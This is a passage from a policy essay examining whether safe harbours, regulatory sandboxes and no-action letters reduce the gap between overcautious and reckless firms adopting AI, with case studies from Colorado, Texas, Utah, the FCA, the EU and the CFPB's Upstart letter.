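A safe harbour with a limit of 4 earns a lender 64. That is just enough to bring the closely supervised lender down from 4.6, because it will give up a little business for certainty. It is far too little for the lightly supervised lender, which uses the harbour only when the limit reaches about 4.7, so a limit of 4 widens the gap between them.

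With a limit of 7, the gap disappears, but customers suffer so much more harm that the safe harbour is worse than none. The safe harbour breaks even at about 6.1. In this example, the regulator therefore has to set the limit between 4.7 and 6.1, but it probably left the law vague because it didn't know the best level.

Qualifying also costs money. With the harbour at 5, the closely supervised lender gains about £11,400 by entering, and the lightly supervised one only about £3,000. If the paperwork cost £5,000, the closely supervised lender would still enter, moving from 4.6 to 5, while the lightly supervised one would stay at 6.45. The same would happen if courts set the presumption aside 65% of the time: the closely supervised lender would stay at 5 and the other would leave. So an expensive or unreliable harbour corrects some overcaution but hardly reduces recklessness.

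A firm that the regulator almost never checks will ignore a harbour at 5, just as it would cross a clear line there.

### Doctors who follow the guidelines

In 1990 Maine's legislature set up a safe harbour project that let doctors in four specialties defend themselves against malpractice suits by proving that they had followed official guidelines. One guideline told emergency doctors when a patient with a possible neck injury didn't need an X-ray, the kind of test that doctors order for fear of being sued. Patients' lawyers couldn't use the guidelines against a doctor who hadn't followed them.

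Doctors hardly ever raised the defence, and Maine's insurance regulator later found no measurable effect on claims or on what they cost.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and found that about 1%, or some three claims, would have ended differently if the state had protected doctors who followed guidelines. Usually no guideline fitted the case, or the doctor hadn't followed the one that did. The researchers thought the main benefit of such a law might be safer care, if it led more doctors to follow guidelines.

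The closely supervised lender has an expected liability of about £7,300. A safe harbour that changed 1% of outcomes would save it about £73, too little to justify redesigning its business.

The Oregon figure may understate the benefit of safe harbours, because past claims can't show which suits a safe harbour would have deterred patients' lawyers from bringing, and a doctor may value reassurance at more than its financial worth. Frakes found large changes in practice when states changed the malpractice standard itself. But that change applied to every patient a doctor saw, while a guideline protects a doctor only in the situations its drafters anticipated. A doctor deciding whether to act on an AI system's sepsis warning often has no guideline to follow yet. Maine's law also did nothing to discourage carelessness, because a doctor who ignored the guidelines was no worse off than before.

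### Written security programmes

Data security law is a closer comparison for AI, since it also requires firms to take reasonable care with a technology that keeps changing. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives firms sued over a data breach an affirmative defence if they had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law's requirements depend on the firm's size and resources, and firms have a year to catch up when a framework changes. Several other states have copied the idea.

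There is little evidence on whether the Ohio defence works. Court decisions that depend on it are hard to find, which could mean that it deters lawsuits, that firms settle before a judge considers it, or that few firms trust it. A researcher could compare breaches in Ohio and neighbouring states before and after 2018, although firms with better security may notice more breaches.

An older and more precise protection exists in most American states, which require firms to tell customers about a breach unless the lost data was encrypted. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no fall in publicised losses at hospitals that used encryption. Losses through staff fraud and missing equipment rose, possibly because people took less care with data they thought was safe. The study did not test the legal exemption itself, but it is a warning for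 AI. A lender whose staff read 20% of conversations because the law rewards it might take less care with everything else.

### Colorado's short-lived harbour

Colorado wrote the most elaborate safe harbour for AI adopters and repealed it before anyone could use it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required firms that used AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. A firm would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, unless evidence showed otherwise, if it ran a risk management programme, assessed each system's impact at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change, reviewed its systems annually for discrimination, and gave consumers certain notices.

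A firm could easily tell whether it had completed most of those steps, but the programme had to be "reasonable" given the firm's size, the sensitivity of its data, and frameworks such as NIST's or the international standard ISO 42001. A cautious firm could therefore doubt that it qualified for the safe harbour, just as it had doubted that it complied with the law.

A separate defence covered firms that found and fixed a violation through user feedback, testing or internal review, if they otherwise followed the frameworks. This should reassure a hospital that avoids testing its sepsis tool for bias because the results might be used against it. But firms had to prove that they met the conditions, and both protections applied only when the state's attorney general enforced the Act. They did not apply if a rejected loan applicant sued under another discrimination law.

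The Colorado AI Act's start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the original Act "never implemented".

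The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care, along with the presumption and the framework defence. Firms must instead tell people that they use automated decision-making, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and let people correct their data and ask for a human review. The first duty is very clear, since a prominent public notice where customers deal with the firm satisfies it. Other parts are vague again, since a firm owes a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

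Until 2030 the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that he thinks fixable, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This is almost the reverse of a safe harbour, because it helps a firm only after the state has caught it. If such a period halved the lightly supervised lender's chance of ever paying, from 40% to 20%, the lender would raise its risk from 6.45 to about 8.3. The exception for knowing violations should limit this effect, but under a vague duty a firm can often argue that it didn't know it was breaking the law.

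The attorney general's department has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, but business groups want a firmer commitment. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a statement doesn't bind later decisions and gives firms no basis for planning. The Chamber has an obvious interest in weaker enforcement, but its objection is sound and applies equally to the FCA's similar promise. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that firms will keep using governance frameworks to show reasonable care anyway. If so, the frameworks will serve as an informal safe harbour, but no one will be able to tell in advance how much protection they give.

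### Texas and California

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It gives defendants a rebuttable presumption that they "used reasonable care", and they don't have to do anything to qualify for it. This seems to add little, because the Act's bans mostly depend on intent, such as using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and none of them requires reasonable care.

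The Act also protects a defendant who discovers a violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines, or through internal review while substantially complying with a framework such as NIST's profile for generative AI. The Texas clause requires only that the violation be discovered, whereas Colorado's defence also required the firm to fix it. A different section of the Texas Act gives firms 60 days after a warning to fix a violation and explain in writing how they did so. Violations that a firm can't fix carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

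A cautious firm can't learn what to do from a safe harbour that requires nothing and sets out no steps, and careless firms get the same protection. The safe harbour would most likely ease pressure on all firms. Even that effect may be small, because a firm that doesn't mean to discriminate already had little to fear from the Act.

No firm appears to have used these protections in court yet, but many disputes would end within the 60-day period and leave no public record. Colorado will be easier to study, because its attorney general must report every year from January 2028 how many actions the office filed and how many chances to cure it offered. A firm protected under one statute can still be sued under others. Texas used its deceptive trade practices law when it sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

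California considered a much stronger harbour but did not adopt it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early draft gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a private organisation had certified. The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defence, which is weaker. The governor signed a different law in September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a firm had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

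The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, but the state has until 2028 to decide who may act as an approved auditor. A firm deciding in 2027 whether to pay for an audit won't know how much weight a judge will give it. A good audit will probably help, but the law has added another vague standard to the old one.

### The EU's presumption

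The EU's safe harbour mainly protects companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Before selling a system, the builder must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements on matters like accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Many of these requirements are broad, so European standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. If a builder follows an official standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The builder then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, a label also found on toys and kettles. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that following the standards is voluntary and that the process doesn't depend on a public authority approving each product.

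This route at least sets out the steps, in more detail than any of the American laws. Ahern thinks developers may prefer it to a regulatory sandbox partly because a sandbox can't give them the presumption.

Adopters get only indirect help. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system with the CE mark can be more confident about its supplier, which would ease the British firms' complaint that suppliers won't disclose how their models work. But the bank has duties of its own, including assigning competent people to oversee the system, and the mark doesn't show that it has met them. Nobody has had to rely on the presumption for a high-risk system yet, because the standards are late and the duties don't begin until December 2027.

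### Window dressing

Most of these laws reward firms for having a programme, a framework or an assessment. In the 2003 law review article *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec argues that this is a mistake. American law already reduced liability for organisations with "effective" compliance programmes in fields from environmental law to employment discrimination, and Krawiec found little evidence that they prevented misconduct. Firms can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and judges can rarely tell whether a programme worked, especially after the event.

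If a safe harbour is badly checked, a firm that profits from breaking the law can buy a convincing compliance programme and carry on. An honest firm has to pay for extra procedures it doesn't need, because the law treats firms without them harshly when something goes wrong. Careless adopters would become bolder and careful ones more burdened, which is close to the split the harbour is meant to reduce. Krawiec also warns that companies and the compliance professionals they hire have the greatest stake in how an incomplete law is interpreted, and do much to decide its meaning.

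Suppose the harbour protects any lender with a written AI policy, and nobody compares the policy with the conversations. Both of the made-up lenders write a policy and raise their risk to 10, where the harm to customers cancels out the whole benefit. The gap between them is then zero, so researchers who measured only the gap would count the harbour as a success.

A firm can have all the right documents and still fail. Sullivan & Cromwell filed invented citations despite its AI policy and compulsory training. Its programme may have been sincere, and would probably have qualified for most safe harbours based on a firm's procedures.

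Krawiec accepts that most managers probably do want to prevent violations. The main reply comes from scholars who favour rewarding compliance, such as Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman. They argue that a firm that looks for its own violations will find some, and that unless the law reduces its liability in return, the search only produces evidence against it. This is a strong argument for protecting firms that find and fix problems, as Colorado's 2024 Act would have done, but a much weaker one for protecting firms that only have compliance documents.

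Some procedures also work better than others. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people responsible for results did more to increase diversity than training managers about bias, which had little effect. Lawmakers could reward steps backed by evidence, although hardly any such evidence exists for AI.

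AI leaves records, which gives it an advantage over the ethics codes and training courses that Krawiec had in mind. An inspector can check from a lender's logs whether staff opened 20% of the conversations. But staff could open them without reading them, so a reading quota is easy to fake. The share of bad repayment plans in a sample of conversations would be harder to fake if an outsider picked and graded the sample.

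## Do regulatory sandboxes reduce the split?

In a regulatory sandbox, a selected firm tests a product on a small scale while the regulator watches. This is roughly like having an outsider grade a sample of repayment plans before a lender launches its AI system, instead of only afterwards. Ahern traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who borrowed it from clinical trials. Sandboxes kept the small scale and close supervision of those trials but mostly left out the control group, so it is hard to tell whether sandboxes work.

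### From application to exit

The FCA announced the first sandbox in 2015, mainly for start-ups that sell financial technology (fintechs). Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, describe how firms go through it. The lender with an AI system for customers in arrears might do so like this:

1. Application. The lender describes the system, the test it wants to run, and how it will protect customers and compensate them if something goes wrong.
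2. Selection. The FCA accepts the lender if the system is a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and needs the regulator's support.
3. Agreed limits. The lender and its case officer, an FCA employee who guides it through the scheme, settle on 500 customers, with staff reading every plan before it goes out.
4. Testing. For six months the lender reports regularly, and the case officer points out which requirements apply.
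5. Exit. The lender submits a final report. A start-up can then apply for permanent authorisation.

What happens to the lessons is up to the regulator. It may publish guidance, change a requirement or do nothing.

The limits that protect customers during a test also make the test a poor guide to what the law allows afterwards. When the test ends, the lender knows that the FCA watched it handle 500 customers, with staff checking every plan, and raised no objection. It still doesn't know whether the FCA would accept the way it wants to run the system, with 50,000 customers and staff checking one plan in twenty.

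### Waiving a law or explaining it

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, defines a sandbox as a trial "without some of the usual rules applying" (quoted in Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*). Many schemes, though, relax no rules and only give advice. In AI Live Testing, the FCA may either give a firm individual guidance or waive or modify a requirement (*AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*).

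| Scheme | Who it is for | Does it relax the law? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Live Testing (FCA) | Financial firms with an AI system close to launch | Sometimes |
| AI Airlock (Britain's medicines regulator) | Developers of AI medical devices | No |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Mainly developers of high-risk AI | No, but a firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act |
| Utah's AI agreements | Companies whose AI products run into state law | Yes, by contract |
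| Texas's AI sandbox | Companies testing AI systems | Yes, for up to 36 months |
| Utah's legal services sandbox | Providers that aren't ordinary law firms | Yes |

Waiving a law works well when a precise rule blocks a good product, but it doesn't clarify a vague standard. Lenders don't want permission to deliver bad outcomes, and if the FCA suspended a lender's duty for six months, the lender would be just as unsure how to comply afterwards. Only an explanation of what the duty requires would help.

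### More money for start-ups

Cornelli and colleagues' study is the best evidence on what a sandbox does for the firms in it. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. The study excluded firms with missing data and those that belonged to large groups such as Lloyds or HSBC, which left 56 start-ups. It compared the fundraising of start-ups that had entered the sandbox with that of start-ups that would enter later. All 56 eventually won a place, so the result doesn't come from comparing accepted firms with rejected ones.

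In the two years after entering the sandbox, start-ups raised about 15% more than those yet to enter, or about $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%, which is the source of the often-quoted 50% increase. A comparison with 158 similar fintechs that never entered gave almost the same increase in funding. Three-quarters of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the similar fintechs.

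The 15% estimate is less reliable than the 50% one. Start-ups raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. With that many zeros, the estimated percentage can depend on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. But they got similar results with other ways of handling the zeros.

Some of their other findings suggest that the sandbox reduced legal doubt. Start-ups whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less from entering, presumably because they had less need of a case officer. The extra money came especially from foreign investors and investors new to the firm, who would have known least about it.

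The timing of entry could still bias the result, and Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry isn't random. A start-up might apply just as its product is becoming attractive to investors for other reasons, or delay raising money until it can show them that the FCA has accepted it. The FCA doesn't publish the names of firms it rejects, so outsiders can't compare firms it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

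Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and found no gain after entry. They matched each sandbox company with a high-growth start-up of the same age in the same industry. The sandbox companies had about twice as many employees (22 against 11) and were more likely to raise money. But they raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entering and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. On this evidence, the FCA was mostly picking better companies. It isn't surprising that the two teams disagree, since they used different data, adjusted differently for firms' age and location, and had small main samples (56 start-ups in one and 38 in the other).

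### Why funding is the wrong measure

Even if the 15% figure is right, it doesn't measure whether customers benefit. Investors want to know whether the regulator will let a product on to the market, and a place in the sandbox is a good sign that it will. Cornelli and colleagues didn't try to measure customer outcomes because too little time had passed. A careless start-up with an extra $700,000 can reach more customers and do more harm.

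The study is also about companies that build new products, while the big banks it left out look much more like the firms now adopting AI. Neither study of the British scheme has data on whether timid firms launched more good systems after a sandbox or whether bold ones checked theirs more, so neither can show whether sandboxes reduce the split.

### Fourteen firms

AI Live Testing comes closer, because most of its participants are financial firms adopting AI in their own business. Entry is voluntary and competitive, and a firm must already have a working proof of concept (POC), according to A&O Shearman. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, describes the scheme as a way out of "POC paralysis", where pilots stall, which firms had complained about. Participants get help from FCA staff and from Advai, a London company that checks AI systems.

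The FCA planned two cohorts of roughly 5 to 10 firms each and named seven for the first, which began in October 2025. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists eight for the second, including Barclays, UBS and the credit reference company Experian. Scottish Widows, an insurer owned by Lloyds, is in both, so the scheme has taken 14 different firms. Competition is stiffer for the Supercharged Sandbox, which serves firms at an earlier stage. In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills told participants that the FCA had chosen 23 firms from 132 applications.

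Nobody has evaluated AI Live Testing yet. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) promises a report in the first quarter of 2027. With only fourteen firms, a statistical test could detect only a very large effect, but the report could still be informative if it listed the checks each firm proposed at the start and those it had at the end. If the FCA persuaded some firms to drop checks that did not help customers and others to add checks that did, both overcaution and recklessness fell. A count of the pilots that went live could show only a reduction in overcaution.

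### Devices, prescriptions and high-risk systems

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened the AI Airlock in 2024. The first phase included five technologies, among them software that drafts part of a radiologist's report and a tool that answers doctors' questions from national guidelines. The developers worked with the regulator on problems that existing device law doesn't cover well, such as detecting invented answers and monitoring a model once hospitals are using it. A second phase added seven more technologies in 2025, including a note-taking tool. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved. The regulator has published what it learned, which should help other developers, but hospitals that buy these tools still have to decide for themselves how closely to monitor them.

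Under a 2024 Utah law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement with a company for up to 12 months and extend it for up to another 12. The agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to fix a violation before the state penalises it, and say when the company must compensate users. The first agreement was with ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

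In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone. Other companies can learn more from this about what Utah will accept than they could from most vague standards. But the law on who may prescribe was already clear, so Utah was making an exception to it rather than clarifying it.

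The Texas sandbox, part of the same Act that created the state's safe harbour, lets the state waive some laws for companies that test AI. The Act's own bans still apply. Participants must report every quarter on how their systems perform, what risks they have found and what users think. The agency that runs the scheme must report to the legislature each year, and those reports will be the first source to check for results.

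The EU's sandboxes are the most ambitious. The AI Act as passed in 2024 required every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2026, with enough capacity to keep up with demand and priority for small companies and start-ups. Ahern, who examined the countries' preparations as of June 2025, doubts that this will be easy, because regulators need staff who understand both the technology and a law that covers areas from cybersecurity to fundamental rights. Ahern also writes that sandboxes take up so much of regulators' time that they help "the chosen few", while simpler advice services can reach far more small firms.

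Ahern also worries that 27 countries will interpret the same Act differently, and that developers will then shop around for the most convenient sandbox. That would create a new version of the split. Two developers with identical systems could leave different sandboxes with different ideas of how much human oversight the Act requires, each with a regulator's agreement.

It is also unclear how many developers will take part. The authorities can't relax the law for them, they may not want to show unfinished work to officials, and completing the sandbox doesn't give them a presumption of compliance. They also have little reason to hurry, because the high-risk duties have been postponed. Spain, which started early, took 12 high-risk systems into a pilot in 2025 and has since published guides for other companies.

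### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's legal services sandbox has the best harm data of any of these schemes. In August 2020 the state's supreme court began letting selected providers do things that professional rules normally forbid, such as giving legal advice through software or people who aren't lawyers. The court's innovation office sorted applicants by risk and required regular reports on services and complaints.

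The office also defined three harms in advance. A client could get a wrong or inappropriate result, fail to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service they didn't need. These definitions are much more useful than a standard like "competent representation", because someone reading a file can check for each harm.

In the scheme's first few years, providers delivered tens of thousands of services, and the office received roughly one complaint of harm per several thousand services. David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford also concluded, in *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), that the reforms didn't appear to put consumers at substantial risk.

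Complaints are a weak measure, however, because a client with a badly drafted will may never find out. The office would receive one complaint per 5,000 services if 2% of services harmed the client and one harmed client in a hundred complained, but also if only 0.02% caused harm and every victim complained. Independent lawyers could distinguish these cases by auditing services, and the scheme's design allowed for audits of riskier providers. The complaint rate also can't be compared with that of ordinary lawyers, who don't report complaints per service.

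The sandbox's terms later changed for providers that had built businesses around them. The court raised its requirements for staying in the scheme, partly to make providers serve people who couldn't otherwise afford help, and the number of authorised providers fell from about 40 in 2022 to about a dozen in 2025.

### Who applies

Careful firms have more reason to enter a sandbox than careless ones. In the economic model's example of two made-up lenders, suppose a sandbox halves a lender's doubt about where the legal line is but makes it certain that the regulator will notice a breach. The closely supervised lender would have been caught anyway, so entering raises its expected payoff from about £63,600 to £66,500. The lightly supervised lender would lose its 60% chance of escaping detection, and its expected payoff would fall from £72,000 to £66,500, so it stays out even if applying is free.

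The closely supervised lender's risk level also hardly changes, falling from 4.6 to 4.5 when the best level is 5, just as it did when published examples halved its doubt. Only an exact answer from the regulator would raise it to 5. An exact answer would also benefit the lightly supervised lender, but as with the safe harbour, a modest cost of applying would deter it.

The FCA's selection criteria have a similar effect. Its fintech sandbox required a well-developed testing plan and safeguards for consumers, so a firm that hadn't thought about either was unlikely to get in. Respondents to the FCA's consultation on AI Live Testing wanted the scheme kept separate from ordinary supervision, perhaps because they feared that problems revealed in a test would count against them later. Separation might attract more nervous firms, but it would put the FCA in an awkward position if a participant turned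 out to be harming customers elsewhere in its business.

Some firms are careless because they don't know what the law requires, not because they have calculated the risk, and a case officer could tell them. This fits Cornelli and colleagues' finding that firms gained more when the chief executive had no legal background. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 92% of the firms were using the services for the first time and that 37% of applications involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. But the firms it would help most to reach have already launched a system without wondering whether they needed advice.

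### Do the lessons reach anyone else?

The FCA supervises about 42,000 firms. If only one in ten used AI in ways that affect customers, AI Live Testing would have reached about one in 300 of those firms. The FCA has reportedly found AI failings at more than 200 firms, and at 15 places a year it would take 13 years to test them all. The FCA (2026) reported in April that applications to its older sandbox and its advice service had risen by 49% in a year, so demand is growing much faster than the FCA could add places.

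Sandboxes are limited by their size and also because they supervise one firm at a time. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that supervision can't remain firm by firm when many firms depend on the same AI. Testing one lender's chatbot won't show what happens when forty lenders use the same model and its supplier changes it overnight.

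Sandboxes can therefore have a large effect on the split only if they influence firms that never enter them. The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice draw on AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. On 18 November the FCA (2026) added a public collection of real cases of AI adoption across financial services. Nobody has yet measured whether firms outside the schemes read this material or change anything because of it.

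The fintech sandbox provides some evidence that firms outside a sandbox learn from those inside it. Hellmann and colleagues found that when a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's other start-ups raised money after a year. They suggest that imitators learn what the regulator will accept. For example, the first regulated crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

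The link is not strong. It appeared in only some of the quarters studied, and the FCA may have been admitting firms from industries that were about to grow anyway. Like the figures for participants, entry and fundraising measure how bold firms are. Rivals can see that a product reached the market, but the checks that persuaded the regulator to allow it may be in a confidential report. If rivals copy the product without the checks, the sandbox encourages timid firms but makes careless ones more careless. Publishing the agreed limits along with the product, as Utah did with Doctronic's 250 renewals, would let imitators see both.

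## Do no-action letters reduce the split?

A lender that doesn't want a supervised trial can describe its AI system to its regulator and ask for a no-action letter, in which staff promise not to act against the plan.

The promise in a no-action letter is narrower than it sounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American agency that supervises consumer lenders, sent the first such letter about an AI system to the online lending company Upstart in September 2017. Staff wrote that they had "no present intention" of recommending action over Upstart's automated model for approving loans (CFPB, 2017). The letter covered only Upstart and the model the company had described. If the description was wrong or Upstart broke a condition, the letter would no longer apply and staff could recommend action over what the company had already done. Staff could also withdraw the letter at any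 time and for any reason, and it did not bind courts or other agencies.

Some official answers are firmer, because the office that gives them has to stand by them.

| Kind of answer | Who has to stand by it | Can other firms rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB letter of 2017 | Nobody | No |
| Staff letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets | Nobody | Not formally, though many do |
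| Private letter ruling from the US tax authority | The tax authority, if the taxpayer described the facts correctly | No |
| Advisory opinion from the inspector general of the US health department | The department and whoever asked | No |
| Individual guidance from the FCA | The FCA, while the facts stay the same | No |
| Opinion from a bar association's ethics committee | Usually nobody | Lawyers often treat published ones as guidance |

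Even a firm answer covers only what the office has power to decide. The inspector general's opinions deal with kickbacks and similar payments, so a hospital could ask whether it may accept free AI software from a supplier that wants its business, but not whether its testing of a sepsis tool amounts to "reasonable efforts" against discrimination. The tool's developer can ask the FDA how it would classify the product, but the reply is not a formal classification.

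### Upstart's question

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. In 2017 the CFPB interpreted it to cover disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral turns away more people from a protected group without a good enough business reason. Upstart's model used applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records, and education differs between racial groups. When it applied to renew its no-action letter, Upstart (2020) complained that regulators expected lenders to test statistically for disparate impact but had declined to say which results would be unacceptable. British firms had the same difficulty when they asked the FCA whether 90% accuracy was enough.

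In return for the letter, Upstart reported to the bureau every quarter and compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* reported in 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, with an average interest rate on approved loans that was 16% lower. It approved people with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, about twice as often. For 2019, Upstart reported 44% more approvals than the traditional model and interest rates 4.79 percentage points lower.

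These are Upstart's own figures, and the bureau did not replicate them. They also compare two ways of scoring applicants, not lending with and without a letter. Upstart began lending in 2014, three years before the letter, so unclear regulation evidently hadn't stopped it from starting.

The letter may have done more to reassure investors and banks. Upstart argued in its original application that some regulatory certainty would make it easier to raise capital, according to Banking Exchange's *CFPB grants first no-action letter*. Its shares began trading just over two weeks after the bureau renewed the letter in November 2020. Banks that lent through Upstart also had reason to welcome the letter, and by 2021 they were making 1.3 million loans a year on its platform, worth $11.8 billion. CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) attributes part of this success to the letter. It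 notes that competitors had similar models but Upstart became a market leader after receiving the letter, which outsiders seem to have taken as an endorsement. But the bureau's new leaders were explaining in that statement why they disliked their predecessors' policy, and Upstart may have had a better product.

### What the monitor found

Two campaign groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected to Upstart's use of education data. In December 2020, the groups and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants.

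Upstart's reports to the bureau had shown no disparities that called for further analysis. Both findings can be right because Upstart had tested whether its model produced wider gaps than a traditional model would, while Relman Colfax compared Black and white applicants directly, without adjusting for creditworthiness. Relman Colfax cautioned that such a gap doesn't prove a violation by itself, but thought it obliged the lender to look for a fairer model that predicted defaults equally well.

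The monitor identified a fairer model that would probably have worked, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis finished. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* reports that Upstart later rejected the monitor's proposed alternative as too inaccurate but adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It also reports that the monitor found no disparities in pricing and no evidence that the model's variables were close substitutes for race. The final report, in March 2024, ended in deadlock over how to decide whether a fairer model performs as well as the existing one, which was more or less the question that had made the law unclear in 2017.

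### The early end

The renewed letter was meant to last three years. It was stronger than the first because the bureau itself committed not to act, and it covered unfair or deceptive practices as well as discrimination. Upstart had to notify the bureau before making significant changes to its model.

In April 2022 Upstart announced that it wanted to add a large number of variables. The bureau asked for more time to review them, and Upstart asked to give up the letter instead. The bureau ended it in June. (The Congressional Research Service later described this as the bureau rescinding the letter, but the order granted Upstart's own request.)

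According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the bureau stated in the order that it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law. The letter had postponed that question, and after nearly five years of quarterly reports, neither Upstart nor anyone else knew the answer.

The process may still have made Upstart more careful. An Upstart executive quoted by Banking Dive wrote that the process's rigour had "made us a better company". That may partly be politeness towards a regulator, but a lender that must report its approval rates by race every quarter probably looks at them more often.

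### A policy that keeps changing

The CFPB has rewritten its no-action letter policy with almost every change of leadership. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) counts ten no-action letters or similar orders from the office that ran the programme after 2018. The bureau scrapped the policy in September 2022 and introduced a stricter one in January 2025.

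Under the 2025 version, the bureau would never approve a letter for one firm alone. It would invite the applicant's competitors to apply too, publish applications for 60 days of comment, and forbid recipients to advertise their letters. Applicants also had to explain how consumers would gain from a product sold "without compliance with the law at issue". That requirement makes sense for a firm that wants an exemption from a clear rule, but it is odd for a lender that believes it complies with a vague rule and wants confirmation.

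The bureau withdrew the new policy in May 2025, before anyone had long to try it. It also withdrew dozens of other documents, including its 2022 advice on explaining loan refusals made with complex algorithms. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), the bureau calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says it plans to cut its enforcement to what statute requires.

The bureau has since answered Upstart's question for every lender with a rule, in force since 21 July 2026, declaring that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may disagree. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision. By October, banks were finding it easier to get a passing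 grade from the bureau's examiners, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts ‘Lighter Touch’ Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026).

A no-action letter is worth little to a lender that hardly fears enforcement by the regulator issuing it. The lender still faces risk from everyone the letter doesn't bind, including states. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that included disparate impact from its AI lending model. A letter from the CFPB could not have prevented this.

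### When one firm's letter becomes everyone's law

SEC staff have published their no-action letters for more than fifty years, and securities lawyers search them much as they search court decisions. In 1986 the staff answered a question from Clover Capital, an investment adviser, about advertising its past results. They listed practices they thought misleading, such as leaving out the effect of fees. Advisers across the industry treated that list as law until the SEC replaced it with a formal rule, adopted in 2020.

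Letters used like this can make firms behave more alike, because a small adviser can read the answer that a larger one paid lawyers to obtain. But relying on them is risky, because a federal appeals court held in 1995 that SEC staff letters bind neither the commission nor the courts, and Donna Nagy found in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (1998) that judges gave them inconsistent weight. Raskolnikov's account of lawyers who grow confident in a shared reading of unchanged law fits this reliance well.

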